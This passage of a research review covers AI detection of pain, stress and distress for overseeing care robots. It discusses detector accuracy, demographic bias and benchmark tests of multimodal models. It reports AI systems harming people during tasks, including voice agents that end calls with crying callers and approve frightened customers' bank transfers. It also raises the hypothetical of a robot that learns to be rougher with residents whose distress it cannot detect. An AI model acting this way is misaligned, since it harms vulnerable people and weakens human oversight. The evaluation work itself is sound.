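Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Tarkhan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.43 for the software, a little under halfway between the two. Since the observed agreement was 56%, this implies that chance alone would produce about 23% agreement: (0.56 − 0.23)/(1 − 0.23) = 0.43.

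Mistaken emotion labels can also make the pain score wrong, because the software multiplies the score by 1.3 when it labels a face angry and by 0.7 when it labels a face happy. A patient who smiled politely at the physician would get a lower score.

Tarkhan and colleagues made the test easier by excluding three people who needed extra opioids, which staff gave for pain above 7. They also made it less relevant by excluding ten people who weren't fully alert. A detector would be most useful for patients like these, but they couldn't have given reliable self-reports to check it against.

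Software can still do better than people at judging pain from facial expressions. In *Artificial intelligence to evaluate postoperative pain based on facial expression recognition*, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) collected 2,810 facial expressions from 1,189 patients before and after surgery. They used each patient's own pain rating, from 0 to 10, as the ground truth, and compared the software with 33 nurses on a separate set of 120 images.

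| | Software | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rating | 53% | 14.9% |
| Sensitivity to pain of 4 or more | 89.7% | 44.9% |
| Sensitivity to pain of 7 or more | 77.5% | 17.0% |

The nurses did very badly, but they lacked most of the information they would normally have on a ward, where they can talk to a patient, watch her try to sit up and look at her chart. Sensitivity is also higher for anyone who tends to give high ratings, so it can't show on its own who judges pain better.

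If the software was exactly right 53% of the time and its average error over all the images was 2.4 points, its wrong scores were off by about five points on average. This is odd, because software that judged pain from the strength of a grimace should mostly make small errors, such as scoring a 7 as a 6. The software may have relied partly on something else in the images, but the summary figures aren't enough to tell. A robot that used it would often judge pain correctly but would sometimes mistake severe pain for mild discomfort.

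The choice of ground truth also affects measured accuracy in hospitals. HealthDay's *ASA* describes a 2023 system tested on 69 surgical patients. It was 88% accurate against a scale filled in by observers, but 66% accurate against the patients' own ratings. The two measures also used different cut-offs, since any self-rating above zero counted as pain, so the gap isn't only due to who did the rating. Still, the 88% figure alone would greatly overstate how well the system detected what patients felt.

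Results from intensive care are hard to interpret because many patients there can't rate their pain. In *Deep Learning-Based Pain Classifier Based on the Facial Expression*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied 63 critically ill patients and labelled their faces as relaxed, tense or grimacing. Their software picked the correct label for 56% of still images, and told relaxed faces from grimacing ones with 86% accuracy. Like the scores in the shoulder dataset, these labels measure only facial expression.

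In *Application of deep learning-based facial pain recognition model for postoperative pain assessment*, a team in Zhengzhou, China, concludes that this kind of software has significant potential to recognise different degrees of pain in hospitals, especially severe pain. If that is right, the 44% sensitivity in Babol may reflect that particular system, or its threshold, more than the limits of what a camera can do.

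### Stress in daily life

Stress is harder to detect in daily life than in hospital, where patients stay in bed in view of a camera. Outside, a detector has to pick out stress while people walk, eat, argue and drink coffee. According to Leiden University (2025), about 455 million people used a smartwatch in 2024, and many of these watches provide a stress score.

*Associations between ecological momentary assessment and passive sensor data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) compared smartwatch stress scores with what people said they felt. For three months, 781 students wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4, which uses heart rate and heart rate variability to produce a stress score from 0 to 100. They also regularly answered questions on their phones about their emotional state. For most students, the two measures had "very weak to no associations", according to the paper as quoted in The Star's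 *Smartwatches may be getting your stress levels wrong, study finds* (2025).

A different Garmin model had scored 0.961 in the laboratory, but Amin and colleagues used their own software instead of Garmin's stress score, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much performance drops outside the laboratory. Garmin's formula may be part of the problem, since *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) found that heart rate alone was more closely related to self-reported stress than Garmin's score was.

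But a better formula might not help much. In the laboratory, researchers compare several minutes of induced stress with several minutes of sitting still. On an ordinary day, most stress is milder, and a fast pulse usually has some other cause, such as climbing stairs. Mild stress would weaken the association even if the watch worked perfectly. The students' answers are also imperfect, because a student may not notice that she is tense or may answer after the tension has passed.

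Models built to predict people's reports have done somewhat better. Sahu and colleagues describe a study by Coutts and colleagues, who recorded heart activity from 652 people over four weeks and used heart rate variability to predict whether their weekly self-reported anxiety was high or low. The predictions were right 63% of the time with daytime recordings and 69% with night-time ones, perhaps because sleeping people do little else that affects the heart. An oversight signal would also have to work much faster than a weekly prediction. A robot that lifts patients could not use a prediction about the whole week to tell which lift had frightened a patient, or whether any had.

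## Differences in accuracy between groups of people

Most of the scores so far are averages over everyone in a test. A detector that is 85% accurate on average might detect pain almost every time a robot hurts one patient but rarely when it hurts another. Some of this variation is related to age, sex, ethnicity or illness, so developers can check for it before the robot is used to lift patients.

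### Where the gaps come from

The training data for many detectors includes too few people like those the detectors will be used on. Residents of long-term care are over 83 on average, while the volunteers in the BioVid heat-pain dataset were 20 to 65. Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *SynPain*, point out that wrinkles and the loss of elastic fibres change how facial movements look. Software trained on few old faces might mistake a permanent crease between the eyebrows for a frown, or miss a real frown among the creases.

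Watches may also measure pulse less accurately on darker skin, because the skin pigment melanin may reduce the light that reaches the sensor. *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality* (Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier studies of this effect had mixed results and that none of them measured melanin. *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026) still describes the accuracy of watches across skin tones as uncertain.

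*Structural inequities contribute to racial/ethnic differences in neurophysiological tone* compared skin conductance in about 130 people who had lived through trauma. Black participants had a lower resting level than white participants. If both groups follow bell curves, a randomly chosen Black participant would have a lower level than a randomly chosen white participant about 69% of the time. But the groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they reacted to a threat. A detector that fires at a fixed level would therefore tend to miss more distress in the Black participants, while one that looks for changes might treat both groups alike.

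Some people express distress differently, whatever the sensor. A stroke can weaken one side of the face, which makes a grimace lopsided. Depression may alter the skin's response. In *Emotion anticipation and processing in depression*, patients' skin responded more strongly than healthy people's to unpleasant pictures, but less strongly to coloured cues. A detector tuned to healthy people could therefore overestimate patients' distress when they see the pictures and underestimate it when they see the cues.

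### Bias in the labels

A detector can also pick up unfairness from the people who label its training data. If observers need to see a stronger grimace on a Black face before they call it pain, software trained on their labels will also miss weaker grimaces on Black faces.

In *Seeing No Pain*, Mende-Siedlecki, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested for this bias in four experiments with 635 people, none of them Black. Participants saw computer-generated male faces change from neutral to a full expression of pain over 11 images, and stopped when they thought the man was in pain. In one experiment, the Black and white faces differed only in skin tone. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 1 (full expression), participants saw pain at an average of 0.312 in white faces and 0.345 in Black faces. They also recommended slightly less pain-relieving cream for the Black men, 9.8 grams compared with 10.6 for the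 white men. They recognised anger about equally readily in both groups, so they weren't simply worse at reading Black faces.

The gap is about a third of the difference between one image and the next. It would mostly affect faint grimaces, but those are common in real life. A detector trained on thousands of labels could also learn even a small consistent bias.

Other experiments mostly agree. *What factors fuel racial bias in pain perception and treatment* pooled 40 studies by its own research group, with 6,252 participants, and found that Black observers had the bias too. Hiring more Black labellers might therefore not remove it. Medical students in *Racial biases, facial trustworthiness, and resting heart rate variability* were slower to recognise pain in Black faces and rated it as less intense. However, *How Pain-Related Facial Expressions Are Evaluated* found inconsistent effects of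 race and gender.

Which group's pain is rated lower may depend on who is judging. In *Race and gender biases in assessing pain intensity and medication needs*, Chinese observers gave East Asian faces lower pain ratings than other faces, even after the researchers allowed for how much each face moved. The observers also expected East Asians to be less willing to show pain. In *Racial bias in perceptions of children's pain*, Summers, Pitts and Lloyd found racial bias even for children as young as four to six. Adults, including schoolteachers, believed Black children in that age group felt less pain than white children of the same age.

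These beliefs don't match what people report in pain experiments. *Racial and ethnic differences in experimental pain sensitivity* pooled laboratory studies and found that African Americans tolerated less pain than white participants and rated it as more intense.

An ordinary audit can't find bias in observers' labels, because it scores the detector against those same labels. A detector that matched the biased labels perfectly would get a perfect score for every group. Comparing the detector's results with patients' own ratings would reveal the bias in patients who can give them.

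### Audits by age, sex and ethnicity

Pain datasets of real people are too small for most comparisons between groups, so Taati and colleagues used a commercial image generator to create pictures of 5,355 invented people of five ethnicities, aged either 20–35 or 75–93. Each person has a neutral picture and an expressive one. About half of the expressive pictures show pain, and the rest show other activities, such as talking or laughing.

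The table gives results for two tools. FaceReader is a commercial program that codes facial action units. PwCT is a research system that detects pain in older adults by comparing each face with the same person's neutral face.

| Group | Pictures in which FaceReader found no face | PwCT's AUROC for pain |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–35 | 1.2% | 0.729 |
| Aged 75–93 | 6.8% | 0.663 |
| Women | 2.0% | 0.749 |
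| Men | 6.6% | 0.670 |
| Black | 11.4% | 0.697 |
| White | 1.0% | 0.690 |
| Middle Eastern | 2.2% | 0.721 |
| South Asian | 6.0% | 0.667 |
| East Asian | 0.8% | 0.708 |

FaceReader failed to find a face most often when the person was in pain. It failed on 29.9% of the pictures of Black people in pain, compared with 3.6% for white people. For pictures of neutral faces, it failed on 3.7% and 0.0%. Taati and colleagues suspect that the program's developers trained it on few pained faces. Across all pictures, it failed on 18.8% of those of Black men and 4.8% of those of Black women.

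PwCT had different weaknesses. It did about equally well on Black and white faces but worse on men than on women, and worse on older people, although its makers designed it for them. Its overall score on East Asian faces looks fine, but it scored 0.779 on the young and 0.623 on the old, the lowest score for any combination of two characteristics that Taati and colleagues tested.

Artificial faces make large comparisons possible, but the image generator may draw one group's pain less convincingly than another's, so part of each gap could come from the pictures. In an earlier test on real people, PwCT's estimates correlated with pain scores at 0.46 for men and 0.50 for women, a much smaller difference than in the table.

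Green, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection*, used real faces, from the shoulder-pain videos of 13 women and 12 men. Their four classifiers were 95–98% accurate. These scores are too flattering, because the same people appeared in the training and test data, but the comparison between the sexes is still instructive. The classifier with the most equal accuracy had the least equal sensitivity:

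| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Frames that show pain | 553 of 4,817 | 1,131 of 4,883 |
| Accuracy | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Sensitivity | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| Specificity | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The classifier missed men's pain about twice as often as women's (18.6% of painful frames against 9.5%). It was still slightly more accurate for men overall because most frames, especially the men's, show no pain, and it got nearly all of those right. The most accurate of the four classifiers had a smaller gap, missing 5.2% of men's painful frames and 2.6% of women's. The data include only 12 men, so one or two unusual grimaces could explain much of the difference.

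General-purpose AI models have uneven results too. In *FAIR_XAI*, Chiang, Brennan and colleagues (2026) used two small models, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision, to judge whether people were depressed from written descriptions of their faces, voices and words. Depression lasts longer than the distress that a robot would need to notice. One dataset had 275 interviews, and the other had 44 coaching sessions with 11 people. In the coaching data, sensitivity differed between white and other participants by 33 percentage points for Phi and 6 for Qwen. Accuracy differed between men and other participants by 20 points for Qwen and 9 for Phi. Both models did barely better than chance on these sessions, and 11 people are far too few to establish how well a model works for an ethnic group.

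Differences in accuracy between groups may be larger for sound than for images. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models that take text, images, sound and video, and found the most severe disparities in the audio tasks. These included estimating age, identifying a speaker's gender and transcribing speech, mostly with 120 recordings per group, but none of the study's tasks was distress detection. In one dataset, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, since superseded, estimated age from the voice to within five years for 95% of speakers aged 18 to 29, but for only 10–26% of those in the older groups. Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal labelled nearly everyone female, so it correctly identified the gender of 95% of women but only 1.7% of men.

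A model that guesses ages poorly may still detect pain in voices well. The transcription results are more relevant, because a spoken "stop" is useful only if the machine recognizes it. On short clips, Gemini's word accuracy was 82% in English and 36% in Telugu, so unequal accuracy can also affect signals that people give on purpose.

### People who can't easily report distress

*Identification of technology-based models and efficacy of digital-based pain facial expression assessment* (Ramdhanie, Wanda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 studies of digital tools for assessing pain from children's faces, covering 864 children. It concludes that such tools are more effective than paper scales. But only four of the studies reported the children's ethnicity, and one of those had ten white infants and two Black infants.

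The review includes two studies of PainChek, a phone app, each with 40 infants aged two to six months who were being vaccinated. As in the laboratory, the researchers knew when the pain began and what caused it. The app's success with vaccinations therefore doesn't establish whether it can tell pain from hunger when a baby is crying for an unknown reason.

PainChek is also used in dementia care, which needs its own validation because older people's faces have wrinkles that babies' faces lack, and pain from a condition such as an arthritic hip doesn't start at a set time. Agreement with a carer's pain score would only partly validate the tool, since the carer may rely on the same facial expressions and may share the biases described above.

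PwCT's developers have direct evidence from videos of 95 older people, 48 of whom had severe dementia and lived in care homes. The AUROC was 0.787 for the people with dementia and 0.763 for the others. This fits the earlier finding that pain may be no harder to see in the faces of people with cognitive impairment. However, the labels came from trained observers who scored faces and behaviour, so any pain they missed wasn't counted. Researchers are also evaluating PwCT in four nursing homes in Saskatchewan, where conditions should be closer to those in which a robot would work.

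There is less evidence on other disabilities. Ramdhanie and colleagues list a study of 85 young people with cerebral palsy during physiotherapy and one of 44 children with developmental disabilities after surgery. Both studies used the Child Facial Coding System, a scheme for scoring facial movements, so they tell us more about whether these children's faces show pain than about whether software can detect it.

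The review lists one study of autistic children but gives no sample size, ages or type of pain, which is too little to estimate a detector's sensitivity. An autistic child may keep a still face when something hurts, or show distress in a way that strangers don't recognise. If the observers labelling the data miss such signs, their labels could be wrong as well as the software's output.

Taati and colleagues name stroke, Parkinson's disease and Bell's palsy (a sudden weakness of the facial muscles) as possible causes of misclassification, but leave them to future work. SynPain has no faces made to represent these conditions, so it can't provide an error rate for them. Until someone measures that rate, a care home should assume that a camera will miss pain in a patient whose face barely moves. A substitute for the camera may be hard to find, because Parkinson's can also weaken the voice and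 make it harder to press a button.

### What the remedies fix and cost

Adding people from an underrepresented group until the training data are balanced doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. When Taati and colleagues retrained PwCT on only the men in SynPain, its AUROC for men was 0.574, compared with 0.750 when they retrained it on only the women. Perhaps the artificial women's expressions were clearer examples of pain.

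Balancing a training set by pain can unbalance it by sex. Green and colleagues generated extra painful frames until their training set had as many painful frames as painless ones. More of the original painful frames showed women, so the split between the sexes went from nearly even to 20,630 male images and 27,384 female ones.

Synthetic faces are cheap to generate (SynPain's cost less than $800) and don't compromise any patient's privacy. When Taati and colleagues added SynPain's older faces to PwCT's real training data, the AUROC for real older people hardly changed (0.775 to 0.778). For those with dementia it fell slightly, from 0.787 to 0.778. Average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are real across different thresholds, improved from 0.345 to 0.369. This modest gain would spare staff some false alarms.

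Developers could also set a separate alarm threshold for each group. This works well if a detector gives one group lower scores throughout but still separates distress from calm. It works less well if that group's scores for distress and calm overlap more. Suppose PwCT's scores for painful and painless faces follow bell curves of equal width, and a developer sets the threshold for young people so that it flags 20% of their painless faces. Given the AUROCs in the table, the detector would catch about 51% of young people's pain, but 40% of older people's at the same false-alarm rate. A lower threshold for older people could raise that to 51%, but their false-alarm rate would rise to 28%.

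Using a separate threshold for each group also requires the system to identify each person's group, and Taati and colleagues acknowledge that their five ethnic categories oversimplify ethnicity. Setting each threshold takes enough labelled data from that group, which is hard to collect for groups such as older East Asian men. When FaceReader can't find a face, it produces no score, so changing the threshold doesn't help.

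Developers can also try to make a model ignore group membership. Chiang and colleagues told their models to disregard gender and race. In the coaching data, this eliminated Phi's 33-point racial gap in sensitivity, but the model's judgments became slightly worse than chance. The same instruction widened Qwen's racial gap from 6 points to 47. In the interview data, they penalised models during training for relying on features linked to a person's group. Both models then labelled everybody "not depressed", so sensitivity was zero for every group, while accuracy was still 69.6% because most of the people weren't depressed.

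Software can avoid group categories by comparing each person with their own baseline. PwCT uses a neutral picture of the person to discount their usual wrinkles or lopsided mouth, and a wristband could measure changes from its wearer's resting skin conductance. This should remove much of the error caused by differences at rest, but somebody has to record the baseline while the person is comfortable. If a patient's hip already hurts when the nurse takes the neutral picture, the software may treat that much pain as normal. A later stroke would also make the picture misleading, by changing how the patient's face looks at rest.

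A personal baseline doesn't show how that person looks in distress, either. PwCT still did worse on older faces in SynPain even though it had a neutral picture of every person. In the heat-pain experiments described earlier, a few labelled examples from each new volunteer barely improved the detection of strong pain. Calibration can't help much when a person's face or skin hardly reacts.

### People whose signal almost never appears

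People whose skin conductance barely responds are not rare in research. In *Emotion anticipation and processing in depression*, 19 of 41 patients and 31 of 44 healthy people showed almost no response in more than half of their trials. The researchers left all 50 out of the main comparison and analysed them separately. The pictures and coloured cues in that study were mild, and many of these people would presumably sweat if a robot pinched their arm. *Neural Control of Autonomic Arousal During Threat Anticipation* classified nine of its 69 volunteers as non-responders. Among the studies in *Navigating the garden of forking paths for data exclusions* that excluded non-responders, the share of participants classified this way ranged from 0 to 14%, partly because researchers defined the term differently.

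Leaving these people out can be reasonable in a study of how skin conductance works. But it overestimates how well a wristband would protect its wearers, because the people left out are the ones it would protect least.

Even when a study includes people whose distress is hard to detect, a single average can hide how poorly the detector works for them. Suppose a detector catches 90% of distress in nine-tenths of patients and 5% in the rest. If everybody is in distress equally often, its average sensitivity is 81.5%, which a buyer might find acceptable. In a nursing home with 50 residents, five would have almost no protection, and because the robot's records would show few alarms for them, they would look like the people it hurts least. If the robot learned from its alarms, it could become rougher with those five with almost no penalty. Reporting sensitivity for each resident would expose the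 problem, but calculating it would require another way of knowing when those five are in distress.

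## Benchmark tests of general-purpose AI models

The detectors described so far each do one job, such as estimating pain from a face. A care robot might instead run on a general-purpose model like those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can process pictures, sound and words together and decide what to do next. If that model could recognise distress, the robot wouldn't need a separate detector. But a model may recognise distress without changing what it does, so researchers have to test its perception and its behaviour separately.

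### Emotions in faces

*Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 11,072 photographs of faces from four standard datasets. The models had to pick each person's emotion from a list, and guessing would have been right 12.5–14.3% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, at 61.55%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did worst, at 22.86%. The newer GPT-5 scored 23.23%. Both OpenAI models tended to answer "neutral" when a photograph was blurry, and a program that always answered "neutral" would probably have scored about as well as they did. An alarm that relied on either model would tend to miss a frightened patient if the picture was blurry.

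Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a model recognises distress. Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 score was 0.82 for happiness, 0.60 for sadness and 0.43 for fear, and no other model did better on fear. LLaVA-Next-34B was almost as accurate overall, at 61.20%, but its F1 score for fear was 0.03. (The paper's text calls these figures accuracies, but its own averages show that they are F1 scores.)

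Newer models have replaced all of these, and the scoring method may have made some look worse than they were. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that scoring only a model's written answer underestimates what it can read from a face. Its full title describes models moving from below to above experts' level of agreement on fine-grained emotions. Still, a robot that acts on the written answer gains little from this ability if the answer doesn't reflect it. The same problem occurs with voices.

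### Emotions in voices

Older voice assistants convert speech to text before processing it, which loses the tone of voice. Newer models process the audio directly. *VocalAffectBench* (2026) tested such models on clips with seven possible emotion labels. The best model scored about three times higher than chance but got more than half of the clips wrong. The average score was 35.1%. The models did best on neutral voices and had trouble with fear.

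*Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* also reports a positivity bias in the three models it tested. A model that favours pleasant interpretations would tend to miss distress. The gestures and voices in the study were acted, so the bias may differ with real patients.

Frustration is especially relevant to oversight because people often become frustrated when an assistant makes a mistake. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) made four spoken versions of each of 353 tasks, such as maths and science questions, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated synthetic voice. They played the clips to eight models. When only the voice was frustrated, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the clips as frustrated, but the models detected frustrated wording in 40–75% of clips.

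The frustration in the voice was mild, but people could often hear it. Ten listeners labelled 56% of the frustrated excerpts and 25% of the neutral ones as frustrated, while the models did no better than chance on the same excerpts. Seven of the eight models did detect acted anger, a stronger emotion, in 73–100% of clips.

The frustrated voice had no detectable effect on the accuracy of seven models, and the eighth did better. Luo and colleagues point out that steady performance is not evidence of robustness if the model never detected the frustration. For oversight, some reaction would be desirable even from a robust model. If a user sounds fed up because the assistant has misunderstood the question, the assistant should at least check what the user meant.

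### Where the tone of voice gets lost

A wrong answer about someone's tone doesn't show what went wrong inside the model. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, distinguish three failures:

- **Not perceived.** The part of the model that processes sound loses the tone.
- **Misread.** The tone gets through, but the language model encodes it as the wrong category, such as happy instead of sad.
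- **Unused.** The language model encodes the right category, but its answer doesn't fully reflect it.

They looked for these failures in four models whose internal workings are open to researchers. The recordings contained the same or nearly the same words in different tones, so the words couldn't give the answer away. One dataset, IViE, contrasts questions with statements. The other two, CREMA-D and VESUS, contain emotional speech, including happy, sad, angry and neutral voices. Peng and Nuchged ran three tests:

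1. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the tone from the numbers inside the sound-processing part of the model. They then did the same with a copy whose settings were random. If the probe did much better on the real model, the tone had survived.
2. They applied the language model's own final step, which turns numbers into words, to its earlier layers. This shows which answer the model is leaning towards partway through. If the leaning separated the tones with an AUROC of at least 0.75, they counted the tone as correctly encoded.
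3. They compared the model's answers to the recording with its answers to a bare transcript, and to a transcript with a note stating the tone.

The last comparison gives a measure of how much of the available information the model used:

recovery = (score with recording − score with transcript) / (score with transcript and note − score with transcript)

Suppose a model identifies 25% of emotions from the transcript, 85% when a note names the emotion and 55% from the recording. The recording improves on the transcript by 30 percentage points and the note by 60, so the model's recovery is 30/60, or 50%. The table shows the actual results, with the main failure in brackets.

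| Model | Question or statement (IViE) | Emotion (CREMA-D) | Emotion (VESUS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% (unused) | 48% (unused) | 24% (partly misread) |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 31% (unused) | 23% (not perceived) | 16% (not perceived) |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30% (unused) | 92% (none) | 43% (unused) |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% (unused) | – | 59% (unused) |

DeSTA2.5-Audio has no CREMA-D result because its developers had trained it on that dataset. In seven of the other 11 cases, the model encoded the tone correctly but did not make full use of it. In the most extreme case, DeSTA2.5-Audio's internal states separated questions from statements perfectly, yet it answered "statement" every time unless a note named the tone.

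To test whether the encoded tone could affect the answer, Peng and Nuchged altered the model's internal state while it was running. Pushing Qwen2.5-Omni's state towards "angry" raised the share of angry CREMA-D clips it identified from 37% to 100%. But strong pushes also made it label some clips of the opposite category as angry, so the change lowered the threshold for answering "angry" more than it improved the model's ability to recognise anger.

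Peng and Nuchged acknowledge a weakness in the measure of recovery. A model that generally gives more weight to text than to sound will respond strongly to the written note, which makes its use of the recording look worse. The evidence on the difference between questions and statements is also weaker than the evidence on emotions, because most of the models encoded that difference less clearly.

If models usually have information about tone but don't use it, a better microphone won't help much. Developers could train models to use the tone, or they could connect an alarm to a probe that reads the model's internal activations instead of relying on its answer. The second approach may work only for obvious emotions. When Luo and colleagues probed two models for mild frustration, the probes picked the frustrated clip from a pair 67% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy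 dropped to 61% and 54% at the point where the models produce their answers.

### When the voice or face contradicts the words

Commercial voice systems have a similar gap between perceiving and acting. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in simulated phone calls. In one call, the system played an emergency dispatcher ringing back a person whose call had dropped. The person was crying but insisted that nothing was wrong. All four systems ended the call in all five runs, just as they did when the person was calm. Playing a bank officer, the systems approved an audibly frightened customer's $8,400 transfer in 19 of 20 runs.

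Three of the four systems could reliably tell that the voice sounded distressed when Bartelds and colleagues asked them directly. The fourth, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, called the crying voice distressed in all 20 runs, but it also called the calm voice distressed in 15.

Bartelds and colleagues then told the systems not to act on the words alone if the voice signalled distress or coercion. This helped a lot at the bank, where the systems referred 15 of 20 transfers requested in a frightened voice to staff and still approved most of those requested calmly. In the emergency calls, the same instruction made the systems mention the caller's distress more often, but they kept the line open in only one run of 20. This suggests that a system can describe a caller as distressed and still hang up. The voices were synthetic and there were few runs, so these numbers are rough.

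In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models an image, a sound and a sentence that all pointed to different answers. The four topics were emotion, animals, environments and music. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and condition, answers followed the image most often. Sound had the least influence in 18 of the 20, typically deciding fewer than 10% of answers. Spoken statements had more influence than natural sounds. When the image was a photograph, Gemma 4 followed a natural sound in 0.9% of cases and a spoken statement in 25.4%.

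The results combine all four topics, so the pattern for emotions alone could differ. If it is similar, a robot might give more weight to a patient saying "I'm fine" than to her groan, and more to her still face than to either. By design, none of the three inputs was more trustworthy than the others, so the best response was to point out the conflict. In most conditions, the models pointed it out less than 10% of the time.

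### The same words typed and spoken

If models respond mostly to words, the same words should get the same response whether a person types or speaks them. *Not the Same Protector* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a single story of about 120 words. It includes swearing and mentions crying. The speaker argues with someone over a borrowed perfume, falls down the stairs after a shove, and ends up with a bump on the forehead.

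Lee and colleagues typed the story into the consumer versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, and played recordings of ten people telling it to their voice versions. They collected 30 replies from each. They checked whether each reply told the user to get care, because British medical guidance says anyone with concerns after a head injury should seek immediate medical advice. They also checked whether it asked if the user was hurt or safe.

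| Model | Told user to get care: typed | Told user to get care: spoken | Asked about safety: typed | Asked about safety: spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 | 25 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini | 30 | 25 | 28 | 8 |
| GPT | 30 | 21 | 4 | 15 |
| Grok | 30 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

The models advised getting medical care in every typed conversation, but Grok did so in only a third of its spoken ones. Shorter replies explain some of this, since Gemini's and Grok's spoken replies were about a ninth as long as their written ones. But GPT's replies were about the same length in both forms (typically 113 and 118 words), and nine of its 30 spoken replies still omitted the advice. The GPT result is less certain than the others because Lee and colleagues used a task-oriented version of ChatGPT instead of the ordinary chat.

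GPT asked about safety more often when the user spoke, so voice wasn't worse in every respect. Lee and colleagues also tested the models through their APIs. All 120 API replies advised medical care, and none asked whether the user was safe. These results are harder to compare with the others because they involved different versions of the models. The tests show that a company can't assume its chatbot will respond to speech as it does to typing, though one story can't show how often these products fail injured users in general.

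### Detecting a crisis in text

Distress should be easiest to detect in text, where people can state it outright. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter made by Verily, a health technology company that employs most of them. The filter flags messages that describe a mental health crisis and sorts them by type. For suicide, it had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.8%.

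Those figures cover only the 898 messages that the filter had already flagged, nearly all of which were real crises, so they mostly measure how well it separates suicide from other crises, such as abuse or psychosis. Across all 1,800 messages in the test, sensitivity to suicide was 94.4% and specificity was 99.0%. For crises of any kind, sensitivity was 99.0% and specificity was 99.2%.

Half of the 1,800 messages described a crisis, a far higher share than an ordinary chatbot would receive. The test was also fairly easy. Language models wrote the messages, 91% of the crises were explicit, and the other messages were about topics such as insurance and appointments. Messages from someone who was miserable but in no danger would be harder to classify. On a second set of 794 messages, written by people, the filter still caught 98.2% of crises, but its specificity fell to 85.9%.

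Nelson and colleagues calculated what share of alarms would be real if crises were less common:

| Share of messages that describe a crisis | Real alarms, artificial messages | Real alarms, human messages |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the test sets) | 99.2% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 86.7% | 26.8% |
| 1% | 55.6% | 6.6% |
| 0.5% | 38.3% | 3.4% |

They conclude that people should review the alerts. This is practical for a clinic with a few hundred patients, but much less so for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

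A correct flag also doesn't show how serious the situation is. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) used 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, which a psychiatrist had sorted into four levels, from a passing mention of suicide to an attempt or immediate danger. The lower levels call for support and follow-up, and the highest for emergency care. OpenAI's moderation tool separated the two more serious levels from the others with an F1 score of 0.860, but a program that called every post serious would score about 0.79, because about 65% of the posts were in those two levels. When the tool had to distinguish all four levels, its average F1 score was 0.395, and it chose the most severe level too often. General-purpose models did better, reaching 0.562, when their instructions defined each level in clinical terms.

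### From recognising a crisis to responding well

Many researchers who need to judge thousands of replies now use an AI model to do it. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared an AI judge with clinicians on VERA-MH, a safety test for chatbots. The test's scoring guide covers whether a chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human care, is supportive and is clear about the limits of AI. Clinicians used the guide to rate 90 simulated conversations. Their chance-corrected agreement with each other was 0.77, and the AI judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81, so the judge can apply the guide about as consistently as clinicians do. This agreement doesn't establish that a chatbot that scores well keeps people safe, and the clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism.

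*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to compare 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and, for each conversation, finalised a weighted list of things a good reply should do. The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, the median model met 71.4%, and clinician-approved replies met 98.7%.

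The models were much better at avoiding harm than at helping. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content, 82.5% for recognising the crisis, 70.3% for directing the user to suitable help, and only 46.0% for calming the situation. Even when a model met every criterion for recognition, it missed at least one step towards suitable help 35.3% of the time. Models met every criterion for both recognition and directing the user to help in only about 44% of all conversations.

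In most of these failures, the model replied incompletely but did not abandon the user. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of them and found that the model offered some route to human help in 94.5%, though not always in its final reply. Long replies also had an advantage because they had more room to meet the criteria. Adjusting for length moved the top model to seventh place.

Rein and colleagues investigated why models recognise a crisis but then leave out a step that clinicians consider important. They gave each model one of its own inadequate replies and another that met the criterion it had missed. When shown the criterion, the model could usually identify the reply that met it, but without the criterion, it did not judge that reply to be better. These cases accounted for 85% of the lost marks in the experiment. More training in detection would do little to prevent them, because the models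 already detect the crisis but apply a different standard for what to say next.

A safety filter can also make a model's response to detected distress worse. One model in the test returned no reply in 34.2% of conversations in which the user's distress was escalating, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

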